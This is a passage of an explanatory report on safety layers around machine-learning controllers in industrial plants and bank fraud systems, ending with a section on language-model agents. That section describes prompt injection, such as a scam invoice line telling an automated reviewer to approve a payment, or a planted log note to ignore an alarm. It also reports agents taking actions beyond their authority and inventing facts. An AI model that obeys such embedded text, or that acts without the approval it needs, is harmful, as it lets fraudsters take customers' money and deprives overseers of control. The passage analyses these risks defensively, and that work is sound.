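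The researchers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what experts expected. At low demand, for instance, running two chillers should use more energy than running one. They then cut the model's inputs to those that mattered. They also trained it only on data from days when it had been in control, although they had about ten times as much data from when the old rules were in control.

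Suppliers' claims about how models handle unfamiliar conditions need careful reading. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after changes to the Yokkaichi plant during a maintenance shutdown. But its *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new version began operating in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, the model changed too, so its continued use doesn't show how an unchanged model handles new conditions.

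### Delay and competing controllers

A controller that works perfectly with fresh readings can fail with old ones. Suppose a tank has been 100 millimetres too full for some time, and each minute the controller corrects the whole error in its latest reading. The table shows the remaining error in millimetres.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh readings | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
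| Readings one minute old | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One minute old, half correction | 100 | 50 | 0 | −25 | −25 | −13 | 0 |
| Two controllers, fresh readings | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |

When readings are one minute old, the controller keeps correcting an error that is already gone, so the level swings indefinitely. Correcting only half the error makes the swings fade. A controller trained in a simulator without the delay would learn to correct the full error, because that works best in the simulator.

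Engineers can use simulation to check how a controller handles sensor noise and delays before deploying it. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) added sensor noise and a two-millisecond delay to a simulated fusion device. The plasma's height began to oscillate moderately but stayed within safe limits.

In the last row of the table, two controllers each correct the whole error without allowing for the other. Either would work alone, but together they correct twice as much as they should. Giving each reading to a single controller avoids this, as does making one controller much slower than the other. In Darmstadt, the learned controller acted only every three minutes, while the PLC continued to handle the pumps and valves.

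Controllers can also work against each other without oscillating. In a chiller plant, running the cooling towers harder lets the chillers use less energy. When Luo and colleagues' model controlled both, running the towers harder often reduced total energy use. Two separate controllers, each saving energy on its own equipment, could miss this saving. CISA warns that AI can tie actions together more tightly, which increases the risk of cascading failure. A site with several learned controllers therefore needs to test them together as well as individually.

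### Faults that good control hides

A controller that compensates for a fault can hide it. Suppose the tank has a slowly growing leak. The pump normally runs at 50% of full speed, but now needs another percentage point each day. The level stays at four metres for 50 days and no level alarm sounds. Then the pump reaches full speed and the level starts to fall, leaving the operator no spare capacity to stop it. An alarm on the pump's speed would have revealed the leak weeks earlier.

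Ordinary PID controllers hide leaks in the same way, but a learned controller can make the signs harder to interpret because it changes its settings for many reasons. During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a manager several times to ask if they could stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't considered. The model was working properly, but a faulty one might have looked much the same. In the chiller trials, staff found some data faults only by watching the system closely or after it had automatically lost control of the plant.

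Operators may also be less able to take over when they do notice a problem. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose their manual skills. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, or about 96 times a day, and no longer get that practice.

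## Independent safety systems, limits and fallback

An operator who is out of practice can't be the only protection against a faulty controller. Plants therefore add layers of protection that don't depend on the model, such as limits on its commands and valves that open without electricity. Banks similarly use fixed rules, payment limits and holds. But layers that rely on the same thing can fail together.

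### Four layers around one tank

Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows the usual order: ordinary control, an alarm that prompts the operator, an automatic shutdown and mechanical protection. If the four-metre tank overfills at 4.5 metres, its layers might be:

| Layer | In the tank | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint limits | The model can choose a target only between 3.8 and 4.2 metres | The PLC and its level sensor work |
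| Alarm | Sounds at 4.3 metres | An operator notices and has time to act |
| Safety instrumented system | Closes the inlet valve at 4.45 metres | Its own sensor and valve work, and closing the inlet is safe |
| Physical relief | An overflow pipe carries the excess to a drain | The pipe is clear and wide enough |

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes two kinds of automatic protection. A trip acts once a reading has passed a limit, for example by closing the tank's inlet. An interlock prevents a dangerous action, such as opening the inlet while the outlet is shut for repairs. A trip shouldn't normally reset itself, so a learned controller can't start filling the tank again.

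Physical pressure relief works without software. In a pressurised vessel, a spring holds the relief valve shut until the pressure overcomes it. No model can override the spring, which has no network connection.

Many processes can be made safe by simply shutting off a supply, but others need continued action, such as emergency cooling. Cooling depends on power and water, so those supplies become part of the safety system. Even for the tank, if a town drinks from it, closing the inlet is safe only until the water runs low.

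### How often a safety system may fail

The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives their failure probabilities:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often or continuously |
|---|---:|---:|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
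| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The middle column applies to a system that the plant needs no more than once a year. Suppose the controller would overfill the tank once a year if nothing intervened. HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, or 1 in 100 at best. If the safety system fails 1 time in 200, which is within SIL 2, the number of overfills per year is

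1 × 1/10 × 1/200 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000 years. A learned controller that needed rescuing every month would raise this to one in about 170 years, although the safety system hadn't changed. Engineers would also have to use the right-hand column, because the plant would now need the system more than once a year.

HSE allows an owner to assume that an ordinary controller will have, at best, one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An owner who relies on a lower failure rate has to treat the controller itself as a safety system.

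A safety integrity level applies to the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve, and it depends on regular testing. A safety system may sit idle for years, so a broken switch can go unnoticed until somebody tests it or the plant needs it. If dangerous failures occur at rate λ and tests are T apart, the chance that the system is broken when needed is roughly

λT / 2.

A switch that fails once in 50 years on average has a 1% chance of being broken if engineers test it every year, and a 5% chance if they test it every five years.

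### Handing over before it is too late

The Simplex architecture adds a trusted fallback to the control loop itself. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that isn't fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The safe controller can be much less capable. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller. In the tank, it might only close the inlet.

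The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

Suppose the tank's level can rise by 1 millimetre a second with the inlet fully open. Up to 15 seconds can pass before the valve starts to move, including the wait for the next reading. The valve then takes 40 seconds to close and lets in half the full flow on average. The sensor may read 15 millimetres too low. The highest reading at which the monitor can safely switch is therefore

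4,500 − 1 × (15 + 40/2) − 15 = 4,450 millimetres.

If the valve starts to close only when the true level is 4,490, the tank is still within its limit, but another 20 millimetres of water will enter and overfill it. The margin also has to allow for wear. One ageing valve on the SWaT testbed took almost twice as long to move as it used to. If this valve slowed from 40 seconds to 80, the tank could overfill by 20 millimetres even if the monitor switched at the calculated reading.

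This calculation also gives the latest point at which the safety instrumented system can trip. A Simplex monitor should switch earlier, perhaps at 4.4 metres, so that the trip remains a backup. If the inlet is fully open, the alarm at 4.3 metres gives the operator only two and a half minutes before the trip, less than the ten minutes that alarm guidance assumes a person needs. If a fault raises the level by only 10 millimetres a minute, the operator has 15 minutes. The automatic layers therefore have to deal with fast faults, because the alarm is useful only against slow ones.

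The Simplex approach suits models that change often. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers verify the monitor and the safe controller, so they don't have to repeat the work when someone retrains the learned controller. In a May 2016 rescue they describe, the less reliable controller was a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16. An automatic system pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

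The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the engineers' description of the plant and the monitor's readings. If the level sensor is stuck at 4.1 metres, the monitor never switches to the safe controller. Nesti and colleagues put the monitor and the safe controller in a protected part of the computer, so that an intruder or a crash on the neural network's side couldn't disable them. The monitor can also switch if the network's output is late. They tested the design on a pendulum and a small wheeled robot, which are much simpler than a chemical plant.

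Switching early restricts where the learned controller can be used. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that it can work only where engineers can prove that the safe controller would recover. If they could prove this only up to 4.3 metres, the learned controller could not be used above that, even if recovery from there was possible. The safe controller also has to recover quickly enough, because a chemical reactor that takes an hour to return to its normal temperature may ruin the product in the meantime. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, argue that existing designs set no deadline for recovery and so guarantee only that the system will eventually be safe.

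### Changing an unsafe command

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge but alters its command when necessary. If the controller asks for û, the filter chooses the u that minimises

(u − û)²

while keeping the predicted readings within their limits. The prediction must also end in a condition from which the plant can stay safe, to avoid the problem of the car and the wall. Suppose the level is 4.38 metres, the filter's limit is 4.4, and the controller asks for enough water to raise the level by 45 millimetres in the next minute. The filter reduces this to 20. A Simplex monitor would let the command through or replace the controller altogether.

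Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, tested three safety filters on a simulated process with four connected tanks, adding noise to the controller's commands. At the two highest noise levels, the process was outside its limits in 41% and 49% of steps without a filter, and in no steps with any of the three filters.

A filter can also make things worse. In another simulation, a controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart. In one test, a standard filter left the cart or pole outside its limits in 68% of steps, compared with 23% without a filter. In the harshest tests, the filter found no permitted command. Yin and colleagues attribute its poor results to looking only a short way ahead. The filter also used a simplified description of the cart. Their own filter, tuned by reinforcement learning, kept the cart and pole within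 their limits in every test, but its safety proof covers only linear systems.

A filter therefore needs a fallback for when no command is acceptable. Luo and colleagues' chiller system needed one when its limits contradicted each other. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) treats a monitor and a fallback as standard parts of a filter. Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can also chatter, or switch rapidly on and off near a limit. In a plant, this could wear out a valve. Simplex designs can avoid chattering by waiting before they return control, for example until the level has dropped to 4.2 metres.

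### When separate layers fail together

The estimate of one overfill in 2,000 years assumed that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that the controller, alarm and safety system all use one level sensor, and that 5% of potential overfills, which arise about once a year, begin with that sensor reading too low. None of the three layers responds in those cases, so the tank overfills about once in 20 years. A second sensor would help much more than a better safety controller.

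An identical backup protects against a broken part but not against a design mistake, because both copies contain it. *GURU* (2026), which covers automation in critical systems, cites operating experience with digital control equipment as evidence that such shared software faults are the main cause of simultaneous failure. The established defence is to build the second system differently. For the tank, this could mean pairing an electronic gauge with a mechanical float switch.

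Safety devices of different kinds can still fail at the same time. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. It had a gauge that staff watched and an independent switch meant to stop the filling automatically. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes, the gauge stuck and the switch didn't work. The petrol overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded.

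Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls* (2006) reports that fuel was entering the tank at 550 cubic metres an hour. The gauge stopped changing at about 3 a.m. and the tank was full by about 5:20, so nearly 1,300 cubic metres went in while the gauge showed no rise. A check that compared the inflow with the gauge reading, like the physical-invariant checks described earlier, could have raised an alarm more than two hours before the overflow.

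An intruder can deliberately defeat separate layers of protection. In 2017, attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, reached its safety instrumented system and installed malicious software, later named Triton, that could alter the safety controllers. These controllers were separate from the ones that ran the process, but engineers programmed them from a computer that the attackers could reach. The safety controllers also had a key switch to prevent changes, but the plant had left it in the position that allowed them. The attackers then apparently made a mistake that sent some controllers into their safe state, which shut down the plant and led the owner to investigate.

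If the attackers had made no mistake, the safety system could have appeared normal while no longer protecting the plant. Neither Buncefield nor Triton involved machine learning, but both matter to anyone who relies on a safety system to contain a learned controller. The safety system must be one that neither the model nor anyone who takes over the model's computer can change.

### Limits, holds and appeals in a bank

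Banks can also limit the harm from a model's mistakes without relying on the model. A fixed rule can refuse a payment whatever score the model gives it, for example if the bank has already linked the receiving account to fraud. Like a setpoint limit, a payment limit restricts the harm a wrong decision can do. Suppose a bank allows payments of up to £1,000 a day to new payees. If its model stops recognising one kind of theft and staff take three days to notice, a thief can steal at most £3,000 from each account through payments to new payees.

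A limit on each payment is weaker than a limit on the total, because thieves can split a sum into smaller payments and romance scams involve almost ten payments on average. Payments by app, by phone and at a branch have to count towards the same total. Thieves, and victims following a scammer's instructions, may also try to raise the limit, so a bank can delay any increase by a day.

Extra authentication mainly helps against unauthorised fraud, while a short hold can also help against authorised scams. Since October 2024, a UK bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to delay a payment for up to four business days while it investigates. The hold is useful only if someone uses the time, for instance to speak to the customer or ask the receiving bank about the account. The bank in the earlier example couldn't do this for all of its about 50,000 alerts a day.

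Once the money has gone, the bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze and return it. This limits the damage after other layers have failed, as a wall around a leaking tank does, but it depends on speed. Suppose a criminal receives £5,000 and moves £1,000 out every ten minutes. A report after 25 minutes could save £3,000, but by the next morning there would be nothing left to recover.

An appeal corrects the opposite mistake, when the bank blocks a genuine payment. EU data protection law gives people the right to have a person review some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The reviewer needs the authority to overturn the decision and some evidence beyond the fraud score, or the review will only repeat the original decision. Appeals also need to be quick, because the blocked payment may be rent that is due the same day.

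Successful appeals would also give the bank some of the missing labels for blocked payments. But a scam victim who still believes the scammer may also appeal. A reviewer who confirms only that the real customer wants to pay will then release the money to the criminal.

### When the fraud score is unavailable

A bank also has to decide what happens to payments when its scoring system is down. Suppose the bank with ten million payments a day loses its scores for two hours. About 833,000 payments arrive in that time. About 83 of them are fraudulent, and the model would normally have caught 67 of those. At the UK's average loss of £315 a case, approving everything lets through about £21,000 of extra fraud. If each wrongly blocked payment costs £10, as in the earlier example, blocking everything costs about £8.3 million.

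The calculation favours approval, but it assumes that fraudsters don't notice the outage. Those who do can rush through payments that the model would have stopped. Blocking everything becomes cheaper than approving everything once fraud reaches about 3% of payments, or roughly 300 times the normal rate. Blocking a payment can also cost much more than the £10 average, for example when it stops an employer from paying wages.

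Both defaults may have caused trouble in a single incident in August 2025. German banks noticed millions of suspicious direct debits from PayPal. The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud* (2025) cites a newspaper report that PayPal's system for screening out scams had largely or completely failed. The banks then stopped PayPal payments. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* reports that merchants and customers faced delays.

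The size of the disruption is uncertain. *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, a Reuters story carried by Business Recorder, repeats the newspaper's figure of more than €10 billion, but a banking source put the amount between hundreds of millions and billions. PayPal acknowledged only a "temporary service interruption". None of these accounts shows that the screening system used machine learning, but the same choice arises when any fraud filter fails.

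A better default depends on each payment's risk. The bank could approve small payments to familiar payees, lower everyone's limits, and hold large payments to new payees. If 0.5% of payments were held, about 4,200 would need review during the two-hour outage. Fraud analysts took 51 seconds per decision with a score, and at that speed the reviews would occupy about 30 people for the full two hours. They would probably be slower without scores, so the bank might have to hold fewer payments.

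The bank also has to notice that the scores are missing. If its software records a missing score as zero, every payment looks safe and the bank unintentionally approves them all.

### Running by hand

Plants need a similar plan for losing a model, and often for losing the rest of the control software with it. CISA advises owners to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI control, and to include ways to bypass or replace the model in their emergency procedures. If a model chooses the setpoint, the fallback may be as simple as a fixed value of four metres that the PLC holds. If the PLC or the operator screens have failed too, people have to read gauges and turn valves.

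SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, found that 61% of water facilities in one survey had tested and confirmed that they could run manually without their usual operator screens. In its 2023 survey of industrial organisations, 56% had documented and practised a plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident.

A successful test doesn't show how long a plant could run without its normal controls. In SANS's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, 22% of organisations had suffered a cyber incident in the past year, and nearly 20% of the incidents took more than a month to fix. With just over 330 respondents, that is only about 15 cases, and some of those plants may have kept their normal controls throughout. Still, a plan that relies on staff working double shifts would fail long before a month had passed.

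The work also grows with the number of controls. Operators at the chemical plant in Yokkaichi used to adjust one column's valves about 96 times a day. At a site with ten such columns, operators would have to make an adjustment about every 90 seconds. A plant that has reduced its staff because of automation may therefore be unable to run at full output by hand, however skilled the remaining operators are. It may need to slow production or shut down in an orderly way.

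Loss of skill makes this harder, although the evidence for it here is a warning from CISA, not a measurement. CISA recommends training people to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of a machine, and keeping them involved in decisions so that they stay in practice. A fallback that nobody has used for a year may also contain settings for a pump that the plant has since replaced. A plant could test the staff and the fallback together by scheduling regular shifts without the model, although it would give up some of the savings. Luo and colleagues' chiller trials did something similar by alternating daily between the model and the old rules.

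## Language models and agents in control rooms and fraud teams

An operator who has to run a plant by hand may need to find one procedure in thousands of pages while alarms keep arriving. Fraud investigators also spend much of their time finding and reading records. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can help with both tasks.

In a control room, a language model can explain a procedure, trace a flood of alarms to a few likely causes, or draft a PLC program. In a fraud team, it can gather the records for a case, write a summary and recommend a decision. An agent built on such a model can also act, for example by starting a spare pump or closing an alert. Published work on fraud rarely covers such agents. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) classified 32 sources on fraud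 and online moderation, and only three centred on agents that carry out an investigation in several steps.

Code drafted by a language model can look right and still fail in the plant. Suppose a program should start a tank's pump when the level falls below 4 metres, but the sensor reports millimetres. The program compiles, so the engineering software accepts it, but the sensor reports a level of 3.9 metres as 3,900, which is not below 4, so the pump stays off. Two benchmarks from October 2026 therefore test what the code does. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) checks programs one scan at a time. A scan is one cycle in which the PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. *PLCWorld* (2026) runs code from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and other models in simulated plants.

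### One fraud case through an agent

Suppose the fraud model flags the £900 payment to a new payee, and the bank passes the alert to an agent.

| Step | What the agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reads the score and the reasons for it | The score is misleading |
| Records | Fetches past payments, payee details, call notes and an invoice the customer uploaded | A record is missing, or the invoice or payment reference contains hostile text |
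| Summary | Describes the case | The summary includes an invented fact |
| Recommendation | Suggests releasing the payment | The agent misapplies the bank's policy |
| Action | Releases the payment and closes the alert | The agent acts without the approval it needs |

An early mistake can make every later step look reasonable. If the summary wrongly states that the customer has paid this builder twice before, releasing the payment is a sensible recommendation. A reviewer who reads only the summary cannot notice the mistake.

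### When data become instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in the data a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Ordinary software stores a payment reference as a string of characters, whatever the words mean. A language model receives the bank's instructions and the case records together as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. A scammer could add a line to a fake invoice with an instruction for any automated reviewer to approve the payment. The victim would then upload the invoice, so the scammer wouldn't need access to the bank's systems.

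Gabani cites a large public competition in which all 13 leading models tested were vulnerable to attacks of this kind, with success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. Attacks that worked on one company's model also worked on others. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tries against the most resistant model, and about a 59% chance in 10 tries against the least resistant. Even a low success rate therefore does little to protect a bank that receives millions of payment references a day.

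An agent that reads maintenance logs may act on notes that are outdated or malicious. For example, a technician may have written in a pump's log that the high-temperature alarm was faulty and that staff should ignore it. If the plant has since replaced the sensor, the agent may still follow the note. An intruder who can write to the log could add the same note. The agent could also misread a vibration figure or report a repair that nobody made. An engineer may notice the mistake if the agent only drafts a work order, but it may go unnoticed if the agent can silence the alarm.

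### Invented facts and missing evidence

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested how well a language model sorts money-laundering alerts. Without a system to retrieve evidence, the model invented policies at a rate of 14% and gave inconsistent numbers at a rate of 11%. It also performed worse than older machine-learning models, with a precision of 31% and a recall of 60%. If a bank let it close every alert it didn't escalate, 40 of every 100 suspicious alerts would be closed without an investigation. A version that retrieved evidence and checked its own answers performed best of all the methods tested.

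A much newer model did well at tracing stolen money, but not consistently. Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AMLBench*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 24 real cryptocurrency cases. The agent started with a few known transfers and searched the transaction records for others related to the case. Its median precision was 95% and its median recall 66%. Four of the cases show how it succeeded and failed:

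| Case | Relevant transfers | Transfers submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94% | 1% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 8% | 94% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 17% | 0.5% |

In the Bybit case, the agent's searches returned about 2% of the relevant transfers before it stopped. In the BadgerDAO case, its searches returned all 189, but the only relevant transfer it submitted was one it had been given at the start. An investigator who checked a sample of the Bybit list would find it almost entirely correct and might not suspect that 99% of the relevant transfers were missing. Recall can also understate the agent's work. In another case, it left out 193 relevant transfers it had seen, but 192 of them had a value of zero. Fu and colleagues ran each case once, so the results don't show how much the agent's answers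 vary between runs.

A bank would need other evidence before using such an agent on live cases. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation in Gabani's survey reports how long each decision takes, what it costs in dollars, or whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One of the most detailed evaluations covered 500 card-fraud investigations but didn't test the agent against hostile text. US guidance on bank models excludes generative and agentic AI.

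### Wrong actions in a simulated plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested agents in a simulated plant that makes acetone and purifies it in a distillation column. In 20 scenarios, they introduced one or more faults, such as a failed pump, a leak or a loss of cooling. The agent could start spare pumps, request a few emergency measures and change setpoints within limits. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

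The researchers compared five ways of handling the agent's proposals: applying them without further checks, asking the same language model to review them, simulating their effects, checking them against fixed rules, and combining the rules with a simulation. The rules covered matters such as evidence, authority and operating procedures. The table shows how many scenarios ended in a stop.

| Model | No further check | Same model reviews | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
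|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every combination did better than no agent. The checks made the most difference for the smallest model, Llama, and for an agent that could intervene every five minutes. Having the model review its own proposals was no substitute for the checks, and in two rows it led to more stops than no check. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops mean little.

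In the clearest case of a wrong action, a drum was leaking liquid and an unchecked agent lowered its level setpoint, which made the controller draw off more. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. Identifying faults was less of a problem. GPT-5 nano ranked a real fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios and among its top three in all of them. But in several follow-up trials, it and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a draining drum, even when they had the relevant plant information.

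These results may make agents look more useful than they would be in a real plant. In many of the scenarios where the agents recovered the plant, the main remedy was to start a spare pump, which a simple fixed rule could also do. The researchers didn't compare the agents with such a rule or with trained operators. They also paused the simulated plant while the agent was deciding. With Mistral and the simulation check, a decision took almost seven minutes on average. After the main reflux pump failed, the plant stopped in about seven minutes, and detecting the fault took up to two of them, so the average decision would have come too late on a running plant. GPT-5 nano without the check needed only eight seconds.

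However, all four models are small, and the best models available in late 2026 are much more capable. These newer models might choose better actions, but in four scenarios involving a loss of cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits. In those cases, the right decision may be to call for help or shut the plant down in a controlled way.

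Agents have done better at routine production tasks. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that agents planned sequences of operations for 50 plain-language requests, and 88% of the plans ran successfully and achieved their goals. In separate tests of standard procedures, the share of correct commands ranged from 34% to 100% across five models, and extra training on such tasks raised the lowest result to 61%. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) found that agents performed nearly as well as ordinary PID control in structured tests, provided that software checked their answers and made them try again after a mistake.

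### Actions beyond the agent's authority

An agent can take a helpful action that it had no right to take. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of people and agents working together, treats an action as unsafe if the agent makes a financial transaction without first confirming it with the user, changes a critical system without approval, or goes beyond what the user asked. A run fails the benchmark's action-safety test after one such action, even if the agent later corrects it. This is stricter than judging the outcome. A bank's control has failed if an agent releases a held payment without permission, even if the payment turns out to be genuine and the bank loses no money.

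Limits on authority work best when they don't depend on the model's judgement. In *OperAItor*, the agent had no command for switching off a safety function or changing its limits. Vyas and Mercangöz tested their rules on 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals and blocked 12, including four attempts to bypass a safety function. The rules also didn't prevent unwise actions within the agent's authority, such as lowering a setpoint while the drum was leaking.

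### Why the agencies rule out safety decisions

CISA and its partner agencies wrote in December 2025 that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because it may invent information. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so a model may not always give the same answer to the same alarm.

The *OperAItor* results are consistent with this position. The agents made decisions about keeping production going, while 11 separate safety functions continued to handle safety. Twenty scenarios are also too few to show that an agent is reliable enough to replace those functions. Even a perfect result in 20 independent trials would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 14%, which isn't low enough to establish even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. Showing that an agent met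 SIL 2 would take about 300 failure-free trials that represent the faults that occur in the real plant.

But production and safety decisions aren't entirely separate. An agent that chooses poor setpoints makes the plant rely on its safety system more often, as the leaking drum showed. An agent that wrongly tells an operator that an alarm is false influences a safety decision, even if a person makes it. The evidence is stronger for letting agents suggest or take limited recovery actions, with independent protection in place, than for relying on them to say whether the plant is safe.

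In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published further guidance on agents in general. According to TechInformed, it warns against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks.

### Customers' own agents in bank accounts

A bank can restrict its own agents, but customers have begun to use agents the bank didn't choose. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that large US banks had detected outside agents in customer accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents contacted call centres or seemed to take actions that the customer hadn't requested.

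The report relies largely on unnamed sources and gives no figures for accounts or losses. According to Mills' sources, Morgan Stanley has started blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are also restricting them. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had got into the account without permission.

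These agents weaken several signals that fraud models use. A bank may recognise customers by how they type, move through the app or hesitate before paying, but an agent does none of this as the customer would. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the bank sees an unfamiliar device. The same servers may also log in to thousands of accounts, which would normally suggest a criminal network.

Suppose agents make 1% of the ten million daily payments in the earlier example, and the fraud model flags half of them. That adds about 50,000 false alerts a day and doubles the total. If the bank trains its model to treat the agents' behaviour as normal, a thief with a stolen password can use the same kind of agent, and the model will have the same reason to treat the theft as normal.

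Agents also make it harder to tell unauthorised fraud from authorised scams. If hostile text on a shop's website causes an agent to pay a criminal, the customer didn't choose to make the payment, even though nobody stole their password. A warning on the payment screen doesn't help if the customer never sees it because the agent is making the payment.

### What permissions, approvals and logs leave open

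According to Mills, most banks allow outside agents read-only access, as they already do for budgeting apps, or are moving that way. CISA recommends a similar arrangement in plants, where the OT network sends data out to the AI system and the system has no permanent connection back in. An agent with read-only access can't move money or open a valve itself, but it can still leak what it reads or give a person bad advice. At banks, the restriction also works only if customers connect the agent through the approved channel, because an agent with a customer's password can usually do everything the customer can.

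Giving an AI agent its own identity lets a bank or plant see which actions the agent took, limit its permissions and switch it off without locking out the person using it. CISA advises owners to log AI systems under identities distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. But the identity doesn't show why an agent sent a request. An approved agent that has followed hostile instructions in an invoice still has valid credentials.

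Requiring a person to approve consequential actions can stop a bad payment or command if that person has time to check the original records or a separate sensor reading as well as the agent's summary. With automation complacency, people trust the system too much and may approve actions without checking them. Someone must also decide which actions are consequential. These can include closing an alert, which moves no money but can end the only investigation into a fraud.

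To help investigators reconstruct what happened, logs need to include what the agent read as well as what it did. Fu and colleagues recorded every search and result, even when their agent shortened its working notes. Without that record, they couldn't have known that the agent had seen all the relevant BadgerDAO transfers and left them out. A model's own explanation is less reliable. Gabani cites work in which such explanations differed sharply from measurements of what had influenced the output. Logs also come too late to stop a fast mistake. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that unexpected actions in pursuit of an assigned goal can be hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can grow if the agent keeps working. Hourly caps on an agent's actions, like the payment and setpoint limits described earlier, can restrict the damage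 until someone notices.

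## Suppliers, network connections and shared failures

An hourly cap can restrict an agent, but it doesn't stop an intruder who reaches the equipment another way. Adding a model to a plant or a bank usually adds a network connection and a supplier, and either can fail or give an intruder access, however good the model is.

### What comes with a model

Suppose the operator of the four-metre tank buys a service that predicts when the pump will fail. Readings travel from the historian to the supplier's cloud, where the model runs. The supplier's engineers can log in to the plant to fix problems. They also send a new version of the model every few months and keep copies of the plant's readings and drawings. An intruder can now target the outgoing connection, the cloud service, the remote login, the updates or the stored data, and the plant's staff control only some of these.

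CISA tells owners to prioritize protecting network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents because stolen engineering data can remain useful for years. A pressure reading goes out of date within minutes, but a model trained on such readings may retain information from them for much longer. A bank that sends payment data to an outside fraud service creates a similar store of information about customers' payees, devices and habits, which would help a scammer sound convincing.

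A plant can also gain a network connection without planning to, because some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need internet access. CISA advises owners to insist on being able to switch such features off. It also advises them to ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. If somebody finds a flaw in one component, the owner can use the list to find the affected machines. But an ordinary list of software components won't show whether someone poisoned the model's training data.

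A supplier's update can cause problems without any attack. Suppose a bank reviews every payment that a supplier's model scores above 800. If the supplier retrains the model and the new version scores the same payments about 30 points lower, payments that used to score 820 will score about 790 and go through without review, even though the bank has changed nothing. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, from a forum of firms and officials, record that firms may have limited control over suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice.

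### Letting data out without letting commands in

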